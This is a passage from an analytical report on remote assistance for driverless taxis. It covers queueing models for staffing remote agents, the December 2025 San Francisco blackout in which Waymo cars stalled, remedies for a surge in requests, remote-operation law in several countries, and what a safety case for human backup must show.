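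Waymo's fleet has also grown, reaching roughly 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). At one agent per 43 vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. It would need fewer if requests per mile keep falling, as Waymo expects.

### The queue on an ordinary day

Engineers have long used a simple model to decide how many people a telephone exchange or call centre needs, and it suits a remote centre too. It starts from the load, which is the average number of agents busy at once:

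load = requests per second × handling time in seconds.

Suppose that 3,000 vehicles each make one request an hour and that an agent spends 30 seconds on each request. (The request rate and handling time are invented.) On average, 3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 agents would be busy at any moment.

Twenty-five agents would not be enough. Requests arrive unevenly, and an agent who sits idle during a quiet minute cannot use that minute later, so the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the chance that a request has to wait when c agents face a load of a, provided that c is greater than a:

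P(wait) = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The mean wait over all requests, including those that an agent answers at once, is P(wait) × h/(c − a), where h is the handling time.

| Agents on duty (load of 25) | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 23 seconds | 11% |
| 28 | 46% | 4.6 seconds | 0.1% |
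| 30 | 25% | 1.5 seconds | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 35 | 4% | 0.1 seconds | Practically none |

Going from 26 agents to 30 cuts the mean wait by a factor of 15, while adding five more shortens it by little more than a second. A centre therefore needs some spare agents for ordinary variation, but not many.

The result is sensitive to the handling time. If agents take 36 seconds instead of 30, perhaps because they rewind the video before answering, the load rises to 30, and a team of 30 agents can no longer keep up. Having a second agent confirm a tenth of the answers would raise the load to 27.5, and the centre would need about three more people to keep waits as short as before. Rewinding and confirmation are both affordable precautions, but a company has to staff for them.

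In this model, larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare agents. With the same rates, 20,000 vehicles produce a load of 167, and with about 180 agents, slightly less than a quarter of requests would have to wait. That is a margin of 8 per cent above the load, compared with 20 per cent for the smaller fleet. This is because rises and falls in demand in different places partly cancel out, provided that they are unrelated.

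A real centre differs from the model in several ways. Waymo's cars withdraw most of their requests before anyone answers, which shortens the queue. But agents can answer only the types of question they are certified for. If 10 of the 70 agents can handle a certain type, the centre effectively has 10 agents for those requests.

### When many vehicles ask at once

Erlang C assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. Under that assumption, the centre in the example above receives an average of 25 requests per half-minute, with a standard deviation of 5, so it will rarely receive more than 40. But if heavy rain, a faulty software release or a street festival affects a tenth of the fleet, 300 requests can arrive together. No amount of data from ordinary days would reveal this risk, because the vehicles' problems on those days are mostly unrelated.

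It gets worse if the cause persists. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles need help, that each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, and that each vehicle asks again two minutes after every answer. (These numbers are invented too.) If all c agents are constantly busy, N vehicles share c/h answers a second, so each vehicle gets an answer every Nh/c seconds. It spends h of those seconds with an agent and z seconds driving before it asks again, which leaves

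mean wait = Nh/c − h − z.

With 70 agents, each request waits 429 − 30 − 120 = 279 seconds, or about 4.6 minutes. At any moment, 650 vehicles are waiting, 70 are with an agent and 280 are driving. Answering every request promptly would take about 200 agents. A third of the fleet now needs eight times as much agent work as the whole fleet did on an ordinary day.

Such a queue can add to its own load in several ways. A waiting car may block others, which then ask for help as well. An answer may be out of date when it arrives, so the car has to ask again. If a share p of answers fail this way, the load grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The 30 agents who comfortably handled a load of 25 would fall behind once one answer in six had to be repeated. Cars may also withdraw fewer requests, because a broken traffic light doesn't fix itself while they wait.

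Because Waymo's cities share a pool of agents, a surge in requests from one city can delay help for a car stuck at roadworks in another. The event that causes the surge can also reduce the number of agents, for example if a fire closes a centre. Waymo has four centres and, like Zoox, can move work from one to another. This helps it keep operating if one centre closes, but it doesn't add agents to handle the surge.

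### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The table combines times from Smart Cities Dive and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story based on text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

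| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | It peaks, with about 130,000 customers without power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo is keeping a fire truck from an active fire |
| 6 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana writes that the cars have cleared all the reported locations |

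Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains what went wrong. The ADS treats a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it should. Waymo introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up and some sat in traffic waiting for a reply. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain later testified that the cars had managed well at first, but that requests overloaded remote assistance as the outage continued into the evening.

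ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if Waymo had little more than half that many in the area. Some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says in a filing with the state regulator that a stop on this list does not prove the car needed an agent's help to continue. That is reasonable, since human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. Still, the stops total more than 50 hours.

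Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers did so at least twice. SFCTA counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo had told the regulator in January of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

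The city also struggled to reach Waymo. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises a review of public records by the magazine Fast Company, says that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, while calls to 911 were up by 40 per cent. Waymo told the city that the surge had slowed both its answers to cars and its hotline for first responders, who knew which cars were in the way of an ambulance.

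### Was it only a shortage of agents?

The published numbers do not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request that took an agent 30 seconds, the requests would have kept about 12 agents busy when spread evenly over the five hours before the pause. Even if all the requests had come within one hour, they would have kept about 58 agents busy, and 70 agents could have coped if they had no other work.

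So either the requests took much longer than 30 seconds, cars asked repeatedly, or only some of the agents were available for these questions. All three are plausible. An agent would need time to understand a jammed junction where a police officer is waving cars through, and the 7,000 crossings don't include the times when a car asked and still could not move. It is unclear how many agents were on duty in December.

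Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting and assigning requests badly could also make delays much longer than the shortage of agents alone would. He saw in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one particular car before advice to the next was any use. A queue that treats every car separately would not account for this. Waymo has since introduced a kind of triage, which suggests that the order in which it answered requests was part of the problem.

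Smith also speculated that the cars had lost their wireless connection, or had rejected everything the agents recommended. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed. Lost connections fit poorly with a backlog, because a car without a connection can't join the queue, but both may have happened on different streets.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The pause at 6 p.m., almost five hours into the outage, supports this view. But the software was also partly at fault, because the cars requested confirmation of a rule they already had, and no one had checked what would happen if hundreds of them did so at once.

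### The supervisors' hearing

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, asked what had failed and how Waymo would prevent a repeat. Waymo said about 70 agents serve its entire fleet at any given time. It apologised, took responsibility for the communication failures, and agreed with city officials that its cars rely too much on first responders to move them.

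The company described four changes, here and in its account of December:

- The cars now receive information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.
- Waymo has introduced triage for operational problems.
- Its hotline dispatchers have had more training.
- It is revising its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of agents to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without the ratio and the date, the city cannot judge whether Waymo would handle the next surge any better. At the January conference, the company had called even the number of stalled cars a trade secret. It later released its data on stops, which weakens the argument for keeping the rest secret.

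### Ways to handle a surge

The table applies five remedies to the invented surge of 1,000 vehicles and 70 agents.

| Change | Mean wait per request |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 minutes |
| Reserve staff: 140 agents | 1.1 minutes |
| Priority for the 50 most urgent vehicles | Almost none for those 50, 5.4 minutes for the others |
| Fewer requests: each vehicle asks 10 minutes after an answer instead of 2 | Almost none |
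| A fleet-wide instruction that settles nine questions in ten | Almost none |
| Withdrawal of 500 vehicles | 1.1 minutes |
| Withdrawal of 700 vehicles | Almost none |

Reserve staff are the obvious remedy and the most expensive one. Having 200 agents on duty instead of 70 would mean employing roughly another 550 people, who would have little to do on most days. Staff on call at home would cost less, but they have to log in within minutes to be useful. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Some reserve is sensible, especially for the first responders' hotline, which should have its own staff. But a reserve sized for this surge would still be too small for a bigger one.

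A priority queue costs almost nothing and would have helped the ambulance, but it doesn't add capacity, so the other vehicles wait longer. The difficulty is knowing which vehicles need help urgently. That information has to come from the city's dispatchers and reach the queue without someone first waiting on hold.

Reducing needless requests would address the underlying cause of what happened in San Francisco. In the example, the queue disappears once each vehicle drives for about 6.6 minutes between an answer and its next request. However, eliminating a request also removes a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that cars seldom needed confirmation, but Waymo has not disclosed how often an agent told a car to wait. If agents stopped one crossing in a thousand, removing the check would have let seven cars go when they shouldn't have.

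A fleet-wide instruction lets one person answer the same question for every car, for instance by saying that the power is out in a certain district and the dark signals there should be treated as four-way stops. However, a mistake in the instruction also reaches every car. If agents are wrong 5 per cent of the time and answer 1,000 cars separately, about 50 cars get a wrong answer, whereas a single instruction has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong for all 1,000. It is therefore worth having several people check the instruction before it goes out. This takes a few minutes of work in total, while checking 1,000 separate answers would double the workload.

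Both remedies depend on engineers or agents recognising the cause. Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, given how they handled a blackout. After an earthquake, each car might face different rubble, so no single instruction would work for all of them.

Withdrawing vehicles reduces requests of every kind, so it works even if nobody understands what is causing them. It is one of Zoox's options when its agents get too busy. But a withdrawn car still has to go somewhere. In San Francisco, cars returning to their depots had to cross more dark junctions, and Mawakana wrote that in the congestion it might be best for some to pull over. Withdrawal also leaves passengers without a ride, which would matter in an evacuation if many people depended on robotaxis.

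Stopping new trips works best early, while traffic is still moving. A company could program its software to stop accepting trips in the affected area when the average wait for a remote agent reaches a preset limit, so that nobody has to make that decision during an emergency. For planned events, a city can ask for this before any queue forms. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. According to GSMinfo, the city now uses geofences, virtual boundaries on the cars' maps, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

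## What the law requires of remote operations

In California, emergency officials no longer need a company's agreement to keep robotaxis out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

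The table compares these rules with four others.

| Rules and status | Remote driving | Who counts as the driver | Remote staff | Response times and ratios | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, adopted April 2026 | Allowed, with a permit for each remote driver | Whoever has physical control when the ADS is not driving | Driving licence, and training for each type of task; may work abroad | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials; no ratio | Crashes, immobilised vehicles, system failures, mileage |
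| Germany, automated vehicles, law of 2021 and ordinance of 2022 | Not part of the technical supervisor's job | Not the technical supervisor | Technical qualification and driving licence | Prompt reaction; no ratio | Stored data, which the authority can demand |
| Germany, remote driving, December 2025 to November 2030 | Allowed in approved areas | The remote driver | Aged 21 or over, employed by the vehicle's keeper, working in Germany | One vehicle per driver; 0.2 seconds of latency, or a lower speed | Yearly reports and an independent study |
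| Great Britain, Act of May 2024, not yet fully implemented | No scheme of its own in the Act | Depends on whether someone in the vehicle can take over | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Duties to share safety data |
| China, trial guidelines of December 2023 | Remote safety officers allowed for some taxis | Varies by city | Training and a transport qualification | At least one officer for three vehicles | Key operating data sent to the authorities |

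### California

California's earlier rule, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required manufacturers to run a training programme for their remote operators and certify that each had completed enough of it to work safely. The new rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, and the rules for testing set different conditions for each.

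In California, a remote driver needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean driving record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The manufacturer chooses how many assistants to have on duty, but it must describe how it decides. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a committee hearing, the department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts. Waymo can therefore keep using agents in the Philippines.

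The rules on fatigue also treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently. A manufacturer must describe how it prevents fatigue among remote drivers, and remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow truckers' limits on working hours. The section on remote assistants contains neither requirement, so these rules would not cover advisers who work 12-hour shifts like Aurora's. This omission is hard to justify after an adviser in Austin gave a wrong answer.

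California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a telephone line for emergency services on which a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds. The operator must know the situation of the company's vehicles and be able to immobilise one, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Each vehicle must also have a voice link through which officials standing beside it can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.

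This rule would have helped in December, but it sets a deadline only for answering the phone and none for clearing the lane. The geofencing rule has a similar limit. A manufacturer has two minutes from an official's message to direct its fleet to leave the area. Vehicles inside must then leave, but one stuck behind a fire engine may take much longer than two minutes.

Manufacturers must now report every "vehicle immobilization", which the California DMV defines as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, either in person or remotely. Each report gives the length of the stop and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several that stopped together. The definition leaves out a vehicle that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after an agent replies, so most of the long stops in the San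 Francisco blackout would probably not have counted.

The new reports replace the old ones on disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the ADS switched off for safety. The California State Assembly lists no category that covers how often agents give advice or how often that advice is wrong. A manufacturer must give the department more information about remote assistance in its safety case, including what triggers a request, the response times, and the average and maximum latency, but the rules set no limit for any of these.

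The department could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also impose milder penalties, such as cutting a company's fleet, hours or area, or keeping its vehicles off the road in certain weather. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a vehicle breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but the notice carries no set penalty. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a bill that would add civil penalties, along with duties concerning remote staff and local technicians who deal with incidents. The committee's hearing date was 21 April 2026.

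### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal standard for the staffing, location or response time of remote assistance. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle defect, as it did with the school buses, and it collects crash reports. In his letter of 31 March 2026, Markey asked the agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

On the same day, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill "soon" that would set standards for agents' location, latency and qualifications, and require reporting. By early October there was no clear sign that he had introduced it. It is easy to confuse with two other bills:

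- The AV Safety Data Act would make companies report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced its introduction in the Senate on 29 January, before his inquiry into remote assistance began. Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced it in the House in July 2025.
- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act is Mullin's own bill, from July 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, describes standard procedures for vehicles that meet emergency crews, with a 24-hour hotline, response plans and geofencing. San Francisco leaders support it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

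The stoppage reports could show how often vehicles get stuck, depending on how the final rule defined a stoppage. Neither bill is mainly about what remote agents do, so the promised bill would still fill a gap.

### Germany

Germany has separate rules for advising an automated vehicle and for driving one remotely. A 2021 law and a 2022 ordinance govern advising. The law requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. A vehicle stuck behind the parked van would propose crossing the solid line, and the supervisor would decide whether to allow it. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch constantly.

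As issued in 2022, the ordinance required this person to have an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle technology. California requires far less of an assistant. Such qualifications don't obviously make someone better at seeing whether a lamp is flashing, and the requirement makes it harder to find enough people for a surge.

German law requires a vehicle's keeper to store data including how often and when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, and the latency of the connection. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand these records, but the law doesn't make them public. KBA can therefore get a figure close to the one that all seven American companies withheld from Senator Markey.

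The rules on remote driving are newer and much stricter. The German transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) covers vehicles that a person steers from outside. It came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The remote driver is legally the driver whenever they control the vehicle or ought to. Driver and equipment must both be in Germany, the driver may control only one vehicle at a time, and ordinary limits on driving hours apply. KBA must approve the vehicle, and the state authority must approve the area. The area approval depends partly on the keeper having enough drivers.

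The ordinance limits total latency to 0.2 seconds. This includes the time between the camera capturing an image and the screen showing it, plus the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes, so the limit is stricter than one on network delay alone. The video delay in the Modena trial would have left only 22 to 38 milliseconds for the command.

If latency rises above the limit, the driver may continue at a lower speed:

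adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 seconds / measured latency.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h if latency is 0.25 seconds, and to 25 km/h if it is 0.4 seconds. It then covers the same distance during the delay as it would have at its original speed with 0.2 seconds of latency. This is a sensible way to link speed to delay, but the distance allowed depends on the vehicle's original speed. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle that slows from 80 to 64 km/h still covers 4.4 metres, while one travelling at 10 km/h must slow to 8 km/h to keep the distance at 0.56 metres. A cap on the distance would instead restrict the vehicles that travel dangerously far during a delay.

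CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes the ordinance as a five-year trial. Each keeper must commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers, and whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. Interim reports are due every year and a final report after 36 months.

### The European Union, Great Britain and China

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval to sell a kind of vehicle. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, of August 2022, covers the ADS of fully automated vehicles. It provides for a "remote intervention operator", who can help the vehicle from outside but does not drive it. National traffic law determines who may operate such a vehicle on the road and with what staff, so Germany could write its own rules.

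The British Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. If someone in the vehicle can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody can, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The Act's safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government left most of an operator's duties to later regulations. In June 2025 it planned to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027. The Act does not set up a scheme for remote driving itself. The Law Commission of England and Wales recommended in 2023 that remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight should need official permission, and that nobody should do it from abroad.

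China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that let fully automated taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees. The guidelines set the ratio of one person to three vehicles, which regulators have reportedly loosened since. Cities also have their own laws. Shenzhen's, in force since August 2022, holds the owner or manager responsible for a traffic violation if the vehicle had no driver. Beijing's took effect in April 2025.

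### Regulating inputs or outcomes

Requirements for a staffing ratio, a latency limit or a licence regulate what a company must have, rather than outcomes such as a demonstrated response time or a year without a blocked ambulance. California's 30-second rule is closer to an outcome requirement because a company may meet it with any number of staff.

The case for regulating inputs, such as the ratio of agents to vehicles, is strongest where failures are rare. A regulator can check a ratio before the first trip, but it can learn how often vehicles block ambulances only once they are on the road. To be 95 per cent confident that a company blocks fewer than one ambulance per 10 million miles, it needs about 30 million miles without a single case. Waymo's fleet drives that in under eight weeks, but 50 cars, each driving as much as one of Waymo's, would take almost nine years. Good results on ordinary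 days are also weak evidence of how a company will handle a surge, as San Francisco found. With one agent for every three vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would have 1,000 agents on duty, so 1,000 vehicles could request help at once without queuing, whatever the cause.

One argument for regulating outcomes is that the same ratio gives a company little reason to reduce its requests for help. In the earlier example, 3,000 vehicles kept 25 agents busy on average, so 975 of the 1,000 would be idle, and a company that halved its requests would save no money. The inputs can also be satisfactory and the result still bad, as in Austin. A rule based on the number of illegal passings per thousand school buses would have covered both that case and the software errors, and left Waymo to decide how to fix them.

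However, an outcome rule needs a good measure. An average response time hides the longest waits, and a company can lower it by having its vehicles send more easy questions. A better measure for remote assistance would be the time from an official's call until the lane is clear, with the slowest cases listed individually. Regulators could also test how companies handle surges by requiring a drill in which a tenth of the fleet requests help at once. A new company could run that drill before it had driven many miles.

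Input rules suit remote driving better than remote advice, because delay directly affects steering and a company can measure it continuously. Germany's limits on latency and on vehicles per driver therefore make sense for remote driving, though a latency limit would do little for advice.

Markey's promised bill would set latency and location standards for agents who mostly advise. The best argument for keeping these agents in the United States is that American investigators can more easily inspect a centre and question its staff in Michigan than in the Philippines. His reporting requirement would probably do more for safety than either standard if it covered request rates, response times and wrong answers. Without those figures, a regulator can't choose a sensible ratio of agents to vehicles or tell whether a company has met a target.

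## What a safety case that relies on human backup must assume and show

California's new rules require manufacturers to describe their remote assistance in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each manufacturer must choose its own limits on response time and latency and argue that they are good enough. If its vehicles rely on people to resolve what the software cannot, the argument depends on six claims, and a weakness in one makes it depend more on the others.

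### Six claims and how to test them

| Claim | Measurement that would support it | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle flags its dangerous errors | Share of harmful errors flagged, from a labelled sample that includes driving without any request | More unflagged errors than the case allows, or a cluster of them in one condition, such as night |
| The vehicle is safe while it waits | Collisions, near misses and blocked emergency vehicles per 1,000 stops, by type of road and length of stop | A stop on a rail crossing, or a stopping manoeuvre that injures someone |
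| An agent answers in time | The full range of response times for each type of request, including during a surge | Answers that arrive after the vehicle can safely wait, more often than the case allows |
| The answer is right | Error rate for each type of request, from recorded scenes with known answers | Too many wrong answers on one dangerous type, even if the overall rate is low |
| The vehicle rejects bad advice | Share of deliberately false answers that it refuses in simulation and on a test track | A vehicle that acts on a wrong answer and breaks the law or endangers someone, as in Austin |
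| These safeguards do not fail together | Failure rates of all the safeguards, measured in the same scenes | A single cause, such as a dirty lens, that defeats several of them |

The claim about flagged errors is the hardest to measure, because nobody normally reviews the judgements the vehicle was confident about. In the earlier example of 10,000 judgements, 20 of the 9,722 unflagged ones were wrong. At that rate, engineers would have to label about 48,600 randomly sampled unflagged judgements to find 100 errors. They can find some errors with less work by replaying recorded drives. If the car recognised a cyclist at 15 metres but had missed the same cyclist, in plain view, at 50 metres, the later detection exposes the earlier error. Replay can't reveal an object the car never recognised, so some random labelling is still necessary.

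*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* points out that a minimal risk condition can still carry an unreasonable risk, so a record of completed stops doesn't prove that waiting is safe. The safety case therefore needs a risk limit for each kind of stopping place and evidence about how the vehicle gets there. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey states that its ADS pulls over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 also pulled over without waiting for human confirmation. A safety case for pulling over automatically after a collision would have to show that the car can rule out a person underneath before it moves, and Waymo's letter describes no such check.

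Engineers who test whether the vehicle rejects false answers also have to count the correct answers it rejects. A vehicle that rejected all advice would pass that test, but its remote agents could not help it.

All of this evidence can go out of date. Koopman points out that if the fault behind Waymo's school bus violations was new in the autumn of 2025, the company had collected its earlier safe miles with different software, and those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around a school bus. A new software release can change which errors the vehicle flags and which advice it accepts, so a company has to measure both again after each release. It also has to measure response times again when the fleet grows.

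### How many errors get through

The earlier example can now include the people. The flag marks 80 of the 100 errors and 198 correct judgements, so agents receive 278 questions. Suppose that 5 per cent of the answers come too late, and the vehicle then acts on its own judgement. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the timely answers are wrong, and that the vehicle follows them. The errors that remain are

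- 20 that the flag missed,
- 4 that the flag caught but the vehicle acted on anyway, because the answer was late (5 per cent of 80),
- 5.3 that come from wrong answers (2 per cent of the 264 timely ones).

About 29 errors remain, and nobody had a chance to correct 20 of them. Of the agents' 5.3 wrong answers, 3.8 are new errors, because the vehicle had judged those scenes correctly.

In general, if U is the number of unflagged errors, F the number of flagged errors, A the number of false alarms, l the share of late answers and w the share of timely answers that are wrong, then

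errors left = U + lF + w(1 − l)(F + A).

The table changes one thing at a time, except where it says otherwise.

| Change | Errors left | Of which unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 20 |
| Half as many late answers | 27.4 | 20 |
| Half as many wrong answers | 26.6 | 20 |
| The onboard check rejects half of the wrong answers | 26.6 | 20 |
| The vehicle waits for late answers instead of acting | 25.6 | 20 |
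| Every answer is right and in time | 20.0 | 20 |
| The flag misses half as many errors, with the same false alarms | 20.0 | 10 |
| The flag misses half as many errors, but raises 990 false alarms instead of 198 | 35.0 | 10 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 16.5 | 10 |

Perfect agents would bring the total down to 20. With the company's current agents, a flag that missed half as many errors would also bring it down to 20, and software that made half as many errors would lower it further. Waiting for late answers is the cheapest improvement because it needs no extra staff, but the vehicle must have somewhere safe to wait.

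Lowering the flag's threshold to catch more errors can make the overall result worse. The row with 990 false alarms uses a setting from the earlier table of thresholds, where it was the best of the four if one unflagged error is as bad as 100 false alarms. That comparison assumed that people always answer correctly. Here agents receive 1,080 questions, and about 20 of their timely answers are wrong, which more than cancels the benefit of catching 10 more errors.

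Asking reduces the number of errors only if agents are wrong less often than the vehicle would be on the same questions. In the original example, the vehicle is wrong on 80 of the 278 questions, or 29 per cent, so agents who are wrong 2 per cent of the time would make far fewer errors. But the LiDAR monitor TRIM raised false alarms on half of the good frames when it caught 80 per cent of the bad ones. At that rate, the vehicle would send about 5,050 questions, and without help it would be wrong on 1.6 per cent of them. Agents who are wrong 2 per cent of the time would introduce more errors than they removed, and about 120 errors would remain, compared with 100 if the vehicle never asked.

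This may be too harsh on the agents, since they probably answer needless questions more accurately than hard ones, and some wrong answers only cause a delay. The count also treats all errors as equally harmful. A vehicle is often moving when it makes an unflagged error, but may be standing still when it acts on an agent's answer. If an unflagged error does ten times as much harm as any other, the 20 unflagged errors account for 96 per cent of the harm. A safety case should therefore weight each kind of error by the harm it does, which will usually make the flag and the software even more important.

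### Why an average response time is not enough

An average response time, such as Waymo's "matter of seconds", doesn't show how many answers come too late. Suppose a vehicle can wait safely for 20 seconds. One remote centre answers every request in 5 to 15 seconds, with an average of 10. Another answers 98 per cent of requests in 5 seconds and the other 2 per cent in 255 seconds, which also averages 10 seconds. If the second centre answers 40,000 requests a week, 800 of its answers arrive almost four minutes late. A safety case needs the share of answers that arrive after the safe waiting time, for each type of request and each kind of place.

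Late answers can also be concentrated on a few days. Suppose that 1 per cent of answers are late on 364 days of the year. On the remaining day, a power cut brings five times as many requests as usual, and 60 per cent of the answers are late. Over the year, 1.8 per cent of answers are late, which looks acceptable, but 45 per cent of the late ones fall on that one day. If vehicles act on their own judgement, a late share of 60 per cent leaves 70 errors in the calculation above, instead of 29. If they wait, about 26 errors remain, but the streets fill with stopped cars, as happened in San Francisco during its blackout.

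A remote centre may also have to close. In the earlier queueing example, 30 agents comfortably handled a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on an ordinary day. To keep 30 agents after losing one site, a company needs 60 across two sites, 45 across three or 40 across four. According to Motional's letter, all of its agents work in one centre in Las Vegas, so its safety case for an outage there has to rely on the vehicles' ability to stop without help.

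Rudin, Lettie and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, wrote *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers* (2025) after visits to companies' remote centres. They recommend that every centre have a continuity plan that covers hazards, alternative sites, staffing and cyberattacks, including events that affect several sites at once. They also recommend staffing ratios that change with conditions, based either on agents' measured workload or on the whole system's results.

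The safety case should state when the company will take vehicles off the road. Koopman asks what criteria should make a company stand down once it has proof that its vehicles are breaking traffic law. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, with repeated violations forcing a company to stop operating or to stay out of certain conditions. A company could also set its own limits. For instance, it might stop accepting trips in a district once 1 per cent of requests for remote assistance in the past ten minutes have waited longer than half the safe waiting time, and keep its cars away from school routes after two illegal passings. It needs to choose these numbers in advance, because managers deciding during an emergency will weigh the risk against lost trips.

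### Failures with a shared cause

Nuro's letter describes "multiple independent layers of protection", so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. If the layers are independent, a company can multiply their failure rates. Suppose that agents answer 2 per cent of requests wrongly, that the onboard check would accept a wrong answer in 10 per cent of scenes, and that emergency braking would miss the hazard in 5 per cent. All three layers would then fail in 1 in 10,000 requests.

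But low sun can dazzle the cameras that all three layers use. In the next table, low sun affects 2 per cent of requests, and each layer's failure rate over all requests is unchanged.

| | Ordinary requests (98%) | Requests in low sun (2%) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers wrongly | 1.4% | 30% | 2% |
| Onboard check would accept a wrong answer | 8.6% | 80% | 10% |
| Emergency braking would miss the hazard | 3.9% | 60% | 5% |
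| All three fail | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 340 |

The true rate of combined failure is about 29 times the product of the three layers' average failure rates, and 98 per cent of combined failures happen in low sun. A company that measured each layer separately would miss this, because all three averages would be correct.

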